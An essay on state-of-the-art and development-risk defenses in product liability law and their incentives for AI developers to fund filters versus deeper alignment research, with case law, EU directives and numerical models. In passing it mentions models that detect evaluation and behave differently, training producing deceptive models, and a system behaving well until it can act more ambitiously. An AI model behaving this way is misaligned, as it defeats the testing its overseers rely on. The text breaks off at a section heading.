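# State-of-the-Art Defenses in Product Liability and the Safety Work They Reward in AI

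## What the defenses are, and two kinds of safety work

Product liability is the branch of law that decides when the maker or seller of a product must pay for the injuries the product causes. It often includes a state-of-the-art defense, which is any rule that lets a company avoid paying, or at least strengthen its case, by showing that nobody at the time could have discovered the danger or that nobody knew how to build the product more safely. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, has a defense that excuses a maker if the scientific and technical knowledge of the day did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In the United States, similar rules come from court decisions and state statutes.

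Judges and legislators developed these rules for asbestos, antibiotics and farm machinery. The rules matter for AI because much of how AI models behave still puzzles even the companies that train them, and a defense based on the limits of knowledge is most useful where little is known. What a developer must do to qualify for the defense may therefore affect which safety work gets funded. The requirement could be research, or it could be using the same kind of filter as other developers and keeping good records of test results.

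### Fault, defects and a bottle of soda

Suppose a bottle of soda explodes in a customer's hand. Under negligence law, the customer has to prove that the bottler failed to take reasonable care. To decide this, courts consider how foreseeable the risk was, how grave the harm could be and how burdensome the safeguards were, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). Under strict liability, the customer has to prove only that the bottle was defective and that the defect caused the injury, no matter how careful the bottler was.

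A bottle can be defective in three ways. It has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the maker's own design, for example because it has a hairline crack that other bottles from the same production line do not have. It has a design defect if the design itself calls for glass too thin to hold the pressure, so that every bottle is dangerous even when the factory makes it perfectly. It has a warning defect if the glass is strong enough in a refrigerator but too weak in a hot car, and the label does not mention heat.

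*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) uses the cracked bottle to explain why the case for strict liability was strongest for manufacturing defects. The bottler is in the best position to test and track its bottles, and it can spread the cost of occasional injuries through insurance or slightly higher prices. Customers would also struggle to prove what went wrong on an assembly line they never see. These reasons are weaker when the complaint is about a product's design or warnings. Most American courts now judge designs by weighing their risks against their benefits, and warnings by asking whether they were reasonable. One demanding version of the design test requires the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible and safer one. "Strict" liability for a design is therefore often close to negligence.

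Ausness (2012), in *Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!*, reviewed the American cases and found general agreement that state-of-the-art defenses can apply to designs and warnings but not to manufacturing defects. The defense doesn't fit a cracked bottle, for example, because the bottler already knows how to make bottles without cracks and does so all day.

With AI, almost everything falls on the design-and-warning side of that line. Every copy of a model is the same file. A manufacturing defect would be something like a corrupted copy, or the wrong version on the server, and it would be rare. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal user or invents a drug dose is usually running exactly as its developer released it, so the complaint has to be about the design or the warnings, which is where the defense is available. (A court must first accept that an AI model is a product and not a service. Sharkey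 argues that the scale of the harm it can do is reason enough.)

### What "state of the art" can mean

Terry, in *State of the Art Evidence*, called "state of the art" a campaign slogan for manufacturers resisting strict liability, and a well-chosen one, since the phrase often persuades consumers to buy things. It is confusing as a legal term. Ausness found courts using it for industry custom, the standards of independent bodies, government regulations, and the technical or scientific knowledge that a maker could feasibly use. Even this last meaning combines what someone can build with what someone can know, which differ in practice.

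The bottle example illustrates the three meanings of "state of the art" that do not involve standards or regulations. If every bottler uses the same thin glass, thin glass is the custom. Feasibility is whether a bottler could have bought and filled thicker bottles, regardless of whether anyone had done so. Knowledge is whether anyone could have found out that thin glass bursts in a hot car.

A firm can meet the custom standard and still fail the feasibility standard, as the maker of a corn-picking machine did in *Hillrichs v. Avco*, an Iowa case that Ausness recounts. The machine's rollers caught a man's hand, and he could not turn the machine off quickly enough. The maker pointed out that no cornpicker on the market had an emergency stop. The injured man replied that one would have cost less than fifty dollars to install, and that printing presses, which also use rollers, already had them.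 He won damages for the extra injury that an emergency stop would have prevented.

Knowledge can come long before feasibility. The ancient Greeks understood that steam could drive machinery, but almost two thousand years passed before anyone built a steam engine. A more recent example is *O'Brien v. Muskin*, in which a diver struck his head after his hands slid apart on the slippery vinyl floor of an above-ground pool. Nobody had shown that any other lining was feasible, but New Jersey's highest court still let a jury decide whether the pool's risks outweighed its usefulness. The state legislature soon overrode that approach, and most courts have since rejected it.

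AI developers are often in the pool maker's position. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary rulebook for developers of the most powerful models, lists a model's tendency to "hallucinate" and its vulnerability to people who remove its guardrails as sources of risk. Both problems are well known in the field, and no available method reliably prevents either. For such risks, a defense that depends on whether the danger was discoverable looks nearly worthless, while one that depends on whether a fix was feasible could cover a great deal.

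It is also hard to say when a risk became known. In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, a girl's teeth became discolored after she took an antibiotic that had gone on sale in 1959. In 1956, researchers had found that drugs of its type built up in the bones and teeth of mice. Researchers then found a yellow fluorescence in laboratory animals in 1957 and in heavily dosed patients in 1959 and 1960. Doctors began complaining about patients' stained teeth in 1963. The court left a jury to decide when the maker should have connected the drug to the staining. Findings about AI models also tend to arrive as a series of partial results, but faster.

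European regulators have since added their own definitions, which conflict with one another. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) directs two European standards bodies, CEN and Cenelec, to write technical standards for high-risk systems under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. It defines the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability, based on consolidated science and experience, that is "accepted as good practice in technology". The state of the art need not include the latest research if that research is still experimental. This definition is closest to custom, though it also requires a scientific basis. It matters because a system that conforms to the published standards is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements.

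The *Code of Practice*, which belongs to the same law, gives "state of the art" a different meaning. There it is the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice", and the glossary defines best practice as what developers themselves accept as the best available. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that who decides where the forefront lies is still an open question. It proposes that the wider community of experts decide instead of the developers, and that they count a measure only if it is available, proportionate and open to independent checking.

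Neither definition is a liability rule, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance even with the AI Act. Still, regulatory terms can end up settling legal questions. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) describe an example from medical devices in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*. EU law required makers to reduce risks "as far as possible", and in practice assessors came to accept "state of the art" measures as evidence that a maker had done so. A court hearing a claim about an AI injury could rely on "state of the art" in a similar way, and the outcome might then depend on which definition it used.

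The good-practice definition has another odd consequence. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses an earlier version of it to sort a large catalog of AI risks and remedies. The paper treats knowledge of all the risks in the catalog as part of the state of the art, but it marks some of the remedies as experimental, typically because researchers have shown an effect and know little about the drawbacks. A developer held to that standard would have to know about all the risks but would not have to try the experimental remedies.

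### Deep safety work and surface mitigation

How much this matters depends on what the newest safety measures are. Surface mitigation, as used here, means measures that block particular failures but leave their cause in place, such as filters, refusal rules and warning labels. Deep safety work is research or design that changes how a model comes to behave, or explains why it fails, so that the benefit extends to situations nobody tested.

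Three tests help tell the two kinds of safety work apart. Does the measure work in untested situations? Does it still work when conditions change, such as with a new language, a much longer conversation, or retraining? Does the work produce new knowledge about models? The first test is especially important for AI because a model may detect that it is being evaluated and behave differently. The Code's definition of deception includes this possibility.

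Consider six measures that developers use or fund:

- An output filter is a separate program that checks a model's answers and blocks the forbidden ones.
- Refusal training gives the model examples of requests to decline.
- Red-teaming means having people attack a model to find its failures.
- A safety report sets out the tests a developer ran and their results.
- Interpretability research examines the computations inside a model to explain its behavior.
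- Research on training and goals studies how training leads a model to pursue one aim and not another.

The placements below follow from how each measure works and are judgments, not measurements.

| Measure | Works in untested situations? | Survives changed conditions? | Produces new knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Mostly close to the cases its builders had in mind | Not if someone runs the model without it | Little |
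| Safety report | No | No | Only what the tests behind it found |
| Refusal training | Partly | Partly; retraining can weaken it | Little |
| Red-teaming | Not by itself | Not by itself | Yes, about which failures exist |
| Interpretability research | If the explanation is right and someone acts on it | Uncertain; a new model may need a new analysis | Yes |
| Research on training and goals | That is the aim | That is the aim | Yes |

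The filter and the report clearly belong at the surface end, and research on training and goals at the deep end. The others are harder to place. Refusal training changes the model itself, but it may teach little more than which kinds of request to refuse. Red-teaming is a way of finding surface patches if engineers add the successful attack to a blocklist, and the start of deep work if they trace the attack to something in the training. Interpretability research can produce a great deal of knowledge but protect nobody until someone uses it to change a model.

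Even filters can require invention. The Code's drafters give the example of blocking help with biological weapons without unduly reducing a model's usefulness to biomedical researchers, which they note takes more technical effort than cruder methods.

Surface mitigations can be valuable. The emergency stop in *Hillrichs* was one. It would have left the rollers as dangerous as before, but it would have saved the man from a worse injury for less than fifty dollars. A filter that catches most requests for help with self-harm similarly prevents harm right away. Deep work can fail. A research program may run for years and find nothing useful, an explanation of a model's behavior may be wrong, and a change in training may hide a bad tendency instead of removing it.

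A developer needs both kinds of safety work, but the law could skew the balance between them. If it rewards only accepted practice, it may reward very little of the deep kind, most of which is still research.

### What the defenses might reward

State-of-the-art defenses may push AI developers toward surface mitigation, because filters, test logs and reports are the easiest things to show a court. But a demanding standard of knowledge could encourage deep safety work, because developers could not plead ignorance of what good research would have found. Those more worried about losing the defenses argue that removing them would discourage innovation by making developers pay for harms that nobody could have foreseen or prevented.

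Commentary published by AI Frontiers raised a similar worry about surface work, warning that state AI laws could produce "accountability theatre", with companies generating paperwork instead of making real improvements in safety. The warning was about compliance procedures, but liability defenses would create much the same temptation.

The nearest support for the research answer is Sharkey's argument that product liability forces information into the open. Drug makers keep studying their products after approval partly because lawsuits can expose hazards the regulator missed. But this argument applies to liability in general, and it could justify abolishing the defense as easily as tightening it.

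In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville*, a 1982 asbestos case, New Jersey's highest court refused to let manufacturers argue that the danger had been undiscoverable, partly because it thought liability would push them to discover risks sooner. Commentators objected that this placed an impossible burden on manufacturers and would cause needless bankruptcies. Two years later, in *Feldman*, the same court confined *Beshada* to its own facts and let a drug maker argue that scientific knowledge had been too limited to reveal the danger, but required the company to prove it.

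Ausness sides with the critics because the *Beshada* argument assumes that manufacturers control how fast safety technology develops. They sometimes do, but much technology depends on advances in other industries, which liability cannot speed up. AI developers seem to have more control than most manufacturers, since they decide who may examine their most advanced models and how much computing power goes to safety research. But they also need ideas from universities and rival companies, and some of the problems may simply be hard.

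## An economic model of what liability pays for

Liability affects what a filter or a research program is worth to a developer choosing between them. Economists usually assume that a firm keeps spending on safety until another dollar would save it less than a dollar in damages. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, compared liability with regulation and corrective taxes as ways to control harmful activities. A state-of-the-art defense changes the firm's spending decision by removing some of the damages.

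### The firm's calculation

Suppose a developer spends F on surface mitigation and R on research. Its total cost is

F + R + L

where L is expected liability, meaning the average amount the firm expects to pay to injured people. The cost to society is F + R + H, where H is the expected harm, no matter who ends up paying for it. If L equals H, the cheapest choice for the firm is also the cheapest for society. A defense makes L smaller than H.

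The following numbers are invented, and the units could be millions of dollars. Without any safety work, a chatbot causes expected harm of 100. A filter costs 5 and cuts the harm to 60. Research costs 20 and has a one-half chance of finding a change in training that removes 80% of the remaining harm. Harm falls to 12 if the research succeeds and stays at 60 if it fails, for an average of 36, so the research prevents 24 of expected harm. The filter is a much better bargain, since it prevents 40 for 5, but both are worth buying.

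Under full strict liability, in which the firm pays for all the harm its product does, the filter alone costs the firm 5 + 60 = 65. The filter plus research costs 5 + 20 + 36 = 61. The firm does both. (Real product liability is narrower than this, because the injured person has to prove a defect.)

If the rule is negligence and the court accepts the filter as reasonable care, the firm does not have to pay for the remaining harm. The filter alone costs the firm 5, and the filter plus research costs 25. The research would still prevent 24 of harm, but because the firm would not pay for that harm anyway, the research saves it nothing. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) points out that an injurer avoids liability under this rule just by taking due care.

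In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that American law already treats AI developers roughly this way. If a developer does all the standard fine-tuning, red-teaming and evaluation, and someone then jailbreaks the model to run an internet scam, Weil expects the developer to escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the guardrails were unlikely to hold. Weil compares this to a car accident, where a court will ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle.

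A development-risk defense falls between these two rules. The firm pays only for harm from defects that someone could have discovered. Let s be the share of the remaining harm that comes from discoverable defects. The filter alone costs the firm 5 + 60s, including liability. If research cures discoverable and undiscoverable defects in equal proportion, the filter plus research costs 25 + 36s. Research reduces liability by 24s but costs 20, so it saves the firm money only if s is greater than 5/6. At s = 0.9, the firm's total cost is 57.4 with research and 59 without it. If the research mostly cured undiscoverable defects, which is part of the hope for deep safety work, the firm would gain even less from it.

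A further problem is that research can change what is discoverable. A project that studies why a model fails may reveal defects that nobody could have found before, and the defense would stop covering the harm they cause. The project's records might also become evidence against the firm. If the research makes every remaining defect discoverable, the filter plus research costs 61 and the filter alone still costs 59, so the firm is better off not doing the research.

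That result assumes the research exposes the defects whether or not it finds a cure. If it exposes them only when it succeeds, the expected total is 58, and research still pays. Liability therefore discourages research that may expose defects without finding a cure, which is a common result in interpretability work.

| Rule | Filter alone | Filter plus research | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
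| Full strict liability | 65 | 61 | Both |
| Negligence, filter is enough | 5 | 25 | Filter alone |
| Negligence, court also expects the research | 65 | 25 | Both |
| Development-risk defense, s = 0.9 | 59 | 57.4 | Both |
| Same defense, research makes every defect discoverable | 59 | 61 | Filter alone |

The 5/6 threshold depends on the invented numbers. If the research cost only 5, it would be worth funding whenever s was above about 0.21. But a defense that covers part of the harm lowers the return on every kind of safety work, and the firm will drop the least profitable kind first. In this example that is the research, since the filter is worth buying as long as s is above 1/8. Firms are likely to drop research first in practice too, because it is expensive and often fails.

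### What the court expects the firm to know

A negligence rule can reward research, as the third row of the table shows. If the court decides that a careful developer would have done the research, a developer with only a filter is liable for the remaining 60 of harm. A developer that does the research and uses the filter spends 25 and owes no damages, even if the research fails. The research therefore saves it 40, compared with 4 under strict liability.

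Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied a firm that does not know how dangerous its activity is but can pay a fixed cost to find out. Faure, Visscher and Weber explain the argument in *Liability for Unknown Risks*. A firm that stays ignorant takes moderate care. Research lets it spend less on precautions if the activity turns out to be safer than expected, or take more care and prevent accidents if the activity turns out to be more dangerous. Under strict liability the firm receives both benefits, so it does the research whenever the research is worth its cost to society.

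Negligence can produce the same result if the court asks what the firm should have known. If the court asks only what the firm did know, a firm that discovers a risk has to spend more on precautions, while the people who avoid injury get the benefit. The firm may therefore do too little research.

To apply the better negligence rule, however, a court would have to estimate how much a research project that nobody carried out would have cost and what it would probably have found. AI safety experts disagree about this even for projects under way. Strict liability leaves the estimate to the developer, which is usually better informed. Shavell's model also assumes that a firm can buy a clear answer at a known price, which alignment research does not offer.

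Faure and colleagues derive a test for state-of-the-art defenses from this analysis. A court should accept the defense only if further research would have cost more than it was worth. In the numerical example, the research costs 20 and is worth 24, so the defense would fail even if nobody had yet discovered the defect. The test could excuse a small firm for missing something that scientists already knew, if finding out would have been too expensive for it. A firm with unusual access to information, such as a company with a frontier model on its own servers, might have to know more than the published science.

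A court could instead judge the design by what people know at the time of the trial. *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) examines this practice, best known from the asbestos cases. Using hindsight may encourage research, since a firm can no longer benefit from ignorance, but it may also lead a firm that fears a harsh verdict to test too much or take precautions that aren't worth their cost.

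*Learning by Negligence* (Goeschl and Pfrommer, 2015) reviews the theoretical work and reports Ben-Shahar's finding that negligence rules based on hindsight and those based on the state of the art both lead to either too much care or too little. The one exception was that state-of-the-art rules gave firms the right incentive to invest in safety devices before selling the product. In AI, a filter is more like a safety device than a research program is, so even this favorable result supports the surface work more than the deep work.

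### Inventing safer technology

Research can also produce better ways to prevent harm. *The development of care technology under liability law* (Endres and Bertram, 2006) considers firms that can invest in technology to make precautions cheaper. According to Goeschl and Pfrommer's summary, Endres and Bertram mainly found that strict liability gives the best incentives. The reasoning is similar to Shavell's, in that a firm that pays for all of the harm also benefits from every improvement.

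Under negligence, a court would have to give credit for the new technology in some other way. In *Innovative Negligence Rules*, Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni (2014) assumed that courts cannot verify a firm's cost of adopting a new technology. A court then does not know whether adoption was worthwhile, so it cannot simply treat failure to adopt as negligence. They showed that courts could improve adoption decisions by raising or lowering the standard of care depending on whether the technology reduces or increases expected harm. In an earlier version, Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni (2013) recommended strict liability when the injurer is the one who can adopt a harm-reducing technology. They also argued that a negligence standard should depend mainly on how safe the result is rather than on how much the firm spent.

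For AI, that would mean judging a model by how often it injures people rather than by how many hours of red-teaming it went through. Suppose, in the example, that the court excuses the firm only if expected harm is 12 or less. The filter alone then costs the firm 65. With research, the firm has a one-half chance of meeting the standard and otherwise pays for 60 of harm, so its expected total is 25 + 30 = 55, which is 10 less than with the filter alone. This standard is harder to apply, because a court can count red-teaming hours much more easily than it can estimate the harm a model will do in situations nobody tested.

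Courts often use industry custom instead, which is even easier. In *Torts and Innovation*, Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) argue that relying on custom works like a tax on innovators and a subsidy for firms that copy conventional technology. Suppose the filter is customary and a developer invents a replacement that also costs 5 but reduces harm to 50 instead of 60. A firm that copies the old filter pays 5. If the court treats any departure from custom as negligent, the inventor pays 55 (5 for the filter and 50 in damages), even though its product is safer. Real courts are more flexible, since custom is only evidence of reasonable care, but a cautious legal department might still prefer the old filter.

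*Should 'State of the Art' Safety Be a Defense Against Liability?* (Boyd and Ingberman, 1995) compares a test based on customary practice with one based on technological advancement. It finds that when consumers know too little about a product's risks, as chatbot users probably do, the advancement test improves safety and welfare in a broad set of situations. But Faure and colleagues cite later work by the same two economists in which the customary test tends to produce too little safety and the advancement test too much. The EU's two definitions of "state of the art" for AI, accepted good practice and the forefront of research, differ in much the same way as these tests.

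### Models built for AI and self-driving cars

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models AI liability in a setting where a professional, such as a doctor or an engineer, decides whether to follow an AI system's recommendation. The developer can pay to make the system more accurate, but the professional cannot see how much the developer has spent. The professional can pay to check the system's output, which catches some of the hallucinations.

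A professional who is liable for injuries to other people has the right incentive to check, but the developer then has no reason to invest in accuracy. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the professional may check too little. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the professional liable is better only if checking is critical and liability would lead the professional to check. Once the technology is accurate enough for people to stop checking, the developer should be liable.

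Improvements can also backfire in this model. If the baseline technology becomes more accurate, people may stop checking while checking is still worthwhile. The developer may also build a less accurate system when people get better at checking.

The model gives a clear reason to hold developers liable, but it includes only investment in accuracy, so it cannot show whether the developer would buy a filter or do research. It also treats progress by independent researchers as a free improvement in the baseline, although a large part of the problem for deep safety work is who pays for that progress.

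Models of self-driving cars do include research and development, but they reach different conclusions about strict liability. *Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) fits a model to the US car market in which a monopolist chooses its safety investments, its price and when to start selling. In that model, strict liability makes cars safer in the long run but reduces early safety investment and slows adoption, while negligence encourages early investment without hurting long-term safety. *Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) finds that strict liability on both human drivers and manufacturers leads to more efficient research spending and faster adoption. Its model focuses on roads shared by human drivers and robots. The choice of when to enter the market in *Smart Products* may explain part of the difference. The ranking of the rules seems to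 depend a good deal on the assumptions.

### Liability for what nobody could know

This leaves open whether a firm should pay for harm that really was unknowable. The argument against is that a firm cannot take precautions against a danger it knows nothing about, so making it pay adds to its costs without making anyone safer. Schäfer and Ott make this argument in their German textbook on the economics of private law, which Faure and colleagues discuss, and add that fear of unknown liabilities may drive firms out of useful activities.

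Suppose that, in the example, the research has less than a 5/12 chance of success instead of one-half. The expected reduction in harm is then worth less than the 20 the research costs. Even under strict liability, the firm buys only the filter and pays for 60 of harm that it can't reduce at a worthwhile cost. Injured people receive compensation, which may be reason enough for the rule, but safety does not improve.

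Huber, an American critic of liability law, worried about a worse effect, that a firm might keep selling an old product instead of a safer new one because the new one's risks are less familiar. Vaccines are the usual example. Manufacturers agreed to sell a swine flu vaccine in the United States only after the federal government agreed to be the sole defendant in lawsuits over its side effects. An AI developer could similarly keep selling an older model because its failures are easier to insure.

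The reply is that a risk is often called "unknowable" because nobody has paid for the research that would reveal it. Schäfer and Ott concede that liability can give firms a reason to investigate activities that look harmless. Landes and Posner argued that American product liability would lead manufacturers to invest in safer technology instead of waiting for new information. Manufacturers are also often the first to see early signs of a problem. AI developers have the usage logs, the training data and the models themselves, so the reply seems stronger for them than for a ladder manufacturer, for example.

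How much stronger depends on where knowledge about AI risks comes from. In Shavell's model, the firm can learn what it needs before selling anything. Goeschl and Pfrommer instead assume that some risks become known only when many people use the product, and that everyone can then see the result. They cite a study claiming that more than half of approved drugs have serious side effects that premarket trials missed.

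Under strict liability, each user in the model weighs the expected harm against a private benefit. Nobody rewards users for the information they produce for everyone else, so too few people may use the technology for anyone to learn whether it is dangerous. Under a negligence rule, victims bear some of the expected harm caused by careful users, so more people use the technology. The required level of care keeps out users who have little to gain.

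Negligence does better than strict liability, though, only when the stakes are large and the immediate benefits would not justify anyone using the technology. If the benefits justify some use, strict liability works well when the stakes are large. Existing chatbots look much more like this second case. The argument for negligence might fit a new and risky use of AI better, but third parties would bear some of the harm from the experiment.

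### What even full strict liability leaves out

Strict liability performs well in much of this literature, but it still gives developers too little reason to do research that helps their rivals. Suppose the research in the example costs 30 instead of 20. The developer won't do it, because it prevents only 24 of harm from the developer's own product. If a rival with a similar product could use the findings, the research would prevent another 24 of harm, making it worth 48 to society.

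*Environmental Liability Law and Induced Technical Change* (Endres, Rundshagen and Bertram, 2008) found that such spillovers distort the incentive to innovate, and that negligence can be less sensitive to this distortion than strict liability if the standard of care is suitable. One reason may be that a demanding standard can require a firm to make an investment it would not otherwise find profitable.

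Spillovers probably matter more for deep safety work than for surface mitigation. An explanation of why training sometimes produces deceptive models could help every developer, while a filter tuned to one company's chatbot mostly helps that company. Weil favors strict liability but accepts that developers would still underinvest in alignment research, and suggests prizes, government subsidies and philanthropy to fill the gap.

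Many harms also never lead to a claim. The injury may be too small to justify a lawsuit, appear years later, or be impossible to trace to a particular product. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) describes this problem for AI legal advice, which people often use because they cannot afford a lawyer, though they would need one to sue over bad advice. For some harms, such as the spread of misinformation, Weil expects that nobody would have the right to sue.

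If injured people recover damages for only a share of the harm, research in the original example is worth its cost to the firm only if that share is above 5/6, the same threshold as with the development-risk defense. The filter is worth its cost even if the share is as low as 1/8. Weak enforcement can therefore push a firm toward surface mitigation even if the law provides no defense.

Finally, a firm cannot pay more than it owns, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Amir and colleagues, drawing on Shavell, note that firms will disregard any liability beyond their assets, and they think the problem is acute for small startups that can give legal advice to thousands of people at low cost. The largest developers have much more to lose, but Weil argues that an accident killing a million people would bankrupt any of them and exhaust any plausible insurance policy.

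Suppose the expected harm of 100 comes from a 1% chance of a disaster that does 10,000 of harm, and the developer has assets of 3,000. Without any safety work, it expects to pay 1% of 3,000, or 30. If a filter would limit the harm to 6,000, the developer would still lose all its assets in a disaster, so its expected payment would still be 30. The developer therefore gains nothing from the filter, even though it would reduce expected harm by 40.

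Measures that make the disaster less likely do keep some of their value. If the filter cut the chance from 1% to 0.6%, it would save the firm 12 and cost 5, so the firm would buy it. If the research cut the chance further, to an average of 0.36%, it would save the firm 7.2 but cost 20, so the firm would again forgo it.

Compulsory insurance could make more money available to victims, but it might also weaken firms' incentive to learn about their own risks. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) studies risk-averse firms that can buy insurance before they know how dangerous their activity is. A firm that stays ignorant can buy coverage at an average price, but if it investigates, it may learn that it belongs in a more expensive category. It may therefore prefer not to have the information, even if the information costs nothing.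 Insurers can counteract some of this by raising premiums after bad claims, but if no smaller accidents preceded a disaster, they would have no earlier claims on which to base an increase.

Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. If an AI system does modest harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, the developer would pay extra for the larger risk. How large a harm courts could charge for depends on how common near misses are. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could in effect charge for harms 1,000 times larger than anyone can insure, but with ten, only ten times larger. Weil says this would work worst for a system that behaves well until it has the chance to do something much more ambitious.

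## The EU development-risk defense

In the economic model, research was worthwhile under a development-risk defense only if discoverable defects caused a large share of the harm. European courts have mostly interpreted the defense in a way that makes that share large. A developer probably cannot use the defense for a danger that researchers have publicly described, even if nobody knows how to remove it. Disputes about AI will therefore likely depend on how broadly a court describes a failure when deciding whether it was known, and on how much safety the public is entitled to expect.

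### What the developer has to prove

The defense is now in Article 11(1)(e) of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which replaces a 1985 directive. A directive is a law that each member state must write into its own national law. A manufacturer is not liable for a defect if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect.

The defense matters only after the injured person has proved the defect, the harm and the causal link between them, with some help from rules on disclosure and presumptions. The developer must then prove the defense, so any doubt about what people could have known counts against the developer.

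The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the text that legislators prepared for adoption, includes recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, that treat software as a product even when people use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. They do not treat information as a product, so a developer might argue that a chatbot's wrong drug dose is like a misprint in an e-book. The comparison seems weak because the software itself produced the dose, but no court has applied the new directive yet. The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that people do not use for work. It does not cover discrimination, privacy violations or purely financial losses.

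"Objective" means that the test is the most advanced knowledge that was accessible to anyone, regardless of what the developer itself knew. A startup gets no allowance for its size, though it might under the economic test that Faure and colleagues proposed.

Under the 1985 directive, a court looked at what could have been known when the manufacturer put the product into circulation. The new directive adds the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control. The article joins the two with "or", so a developer could argue that it need only show the defect was undiscoverable at release. But the recital on the defense mentions only the period of control. That supports a stricter reading, in which the developer loses the defense if the defect becomes discoverable while the product is still within its control.

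### Thalidomide and an obscure journal

The defense goes back to thalidomide, a sedative that a German company began selling in 1957 and that doctors prescribed to pregnant women for nausea. The drug caused malformations in about 4,000 babies, according to Izquierdo Grau's *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*. The first draft of a European liability law, in 1976, would have made manufacturers pay even for defects that nobody could have detected. In 1979 the European Parliament proposed exempting them from liability for such defects. The governments could not agree, so the 1985 directive included the defense but let each country remove it.

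The main arguments for and against the defense are still those made when it was first debated. An advisory committee warned in 1979 that insurance against unforeseeable risks would be expensive and might hold back innovation. The European Commission replied that unless producers were liable for those risks, consumers would bear them.

Britain worded the defense more leniently in its own law. A producer could avoid liability if a maker of similar products could not "be expected to have discovered the defect". Britain had already declared that it read the defense in much this way by the time governments adopted the directive, according to the judgment reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*. The Commission sued, arguing that Britain had turned strict liability into negligence.

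The European Court of Justice ruled against the Commission in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). It found that British courts could still interpret the Act in line with the directive, and the Commission had no British ruling to show that they would not. But the court also interpreted the defense strictly. It presumes that the producer had all the scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time, including the most advanced, regardless of the industry's safety practices. The court left national judges to decide what "accessible" means.

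The Advocate General, who gives the court an independent opinion before it rules, went further, arguing that a single view that a product is dangerous makes the risk foreseeable, even if most scientists disagree. Later judges have relied on that opinion. The Advocate General's example of inaccessible knowledge was a study by a researcher in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a local journal that never leaves the region. A European manufacturer could hardly be expected to have read it.

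Few findings about AI are that obscure. Researchers mostly publish in English, online and for free, and Izquierdo Grau adds that machine translation has made ignorance harder to plead in any field. A better modern example may be unpublished research inside a company, which an English judge suggested in 2001. A result that a rival laboratory kept to itself would then probably not count against a developer. The developer's own unpublished result is a harder case, since the developer had access to it.

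The rule about isolated opinions could be severe for AI, because people have speculated in public for decades about how AI systems might go wrong. If all of that speculation counts, very few risks are unknown. A court could reasonably require that an opinion concern the kind of product in question and have some evidence behind it, but the Advocate General did not state either condition.

### Finding a defect and fixing it

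In a real case similar to the exploding soda bottle, a mineral-water bottle in Germany burst because of a hairline crack, although the factory used the latest technology and carried out seven different inspections. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the bottle was defective because customers expect a bottle to have no damage, even microscopic, that could make it explode. The court also rejected the development-risk defense. People had long known that reusable bottles of fizzy drinks could burst, so it did not matter that the factory had been unable to find the crack in this one.

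In *A & Others v National Blood Authority & Others* (2001), the English High Court applied similar reasoning to blood. The claimants were 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Specialists had known since at least the 1970s that donated blood could carry the infection, and thought that 1% to 3% of British blood did. But for much of the period in question, no test could identify the infected bags.

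The blood authority argued that a producer should escape liability if no available knowledge would have revealed the infection in the particular bag. Mr Justice Burton disagreed, holding that once knowledge of a risk is accessible, a producer who continues to supply the product does so "at his own risk". The defense was meant to avoid discouraging innovation by protecting producers from unknown dangers, but the authority wanted protection from a known one. On this view, a rare fault can qualify for the defense only before anyone learns of the problem. Hansard (2001) records that the British government decided not to seek leave to appeal.

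A Dutch court had reached the opposite result in 1999. A patient caught HIV from screened blood because the donor's infection was too recent for the test to detect, a risk the blood service put at one in a million. The Amsterdam court found the blood defective, since the public was entitled to expect blood free of HIV, but accepted the defense because a more sensitive test was not yet practical for screening. An Australian court ruled similarly in 2000 on oysters that carried hepatitis A. The sellers knew oysters could carry the virus but had no way of finding it in the ones they sold.

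The text of the 1985 directive gives the Dutch view some support. Another defense in the same article, for defects that appeared only after the product left the factory, must concern the individual product, so perhaps the development-risk defense does too. The High Court thought the wording could have either meaning and relied on the directive's purpose of making compensation easier. It also noted that the Dutch court was a lower court that may not have heard the opposing argument, and that the Australian statute referred more specifically to "that defect".

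The German and English reading therefore seems more likely to prevail. The 2024 directive refers to discovering "the defectiveness" where the old one referred to "the existence of the defect", but this change in wording does little to settle the question.

There is also a practical argument for it. Burton heard more than twenty days of evidence about what the blood services could have done, and made findings on it in case a higher court disagreed with him about the law. According to the High Court law report, *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), the infection was discoverable in individual donations from 1 March 1990. Under the Dutch approach, a patient's compensation could depend on whether the transfusion came before or after such a date.

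Language models raise the same issue. A developer may know that one in a hundred of its model's answers contains fabricated facts without being able to predict which ones. Under the Dutch approach, the developer could argue that no test would have caught the false answer that hurt someone. Under the German and English approach, the developer would have no defense, because it knew that some answers would contain fabricated facts.

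### Three AI failures

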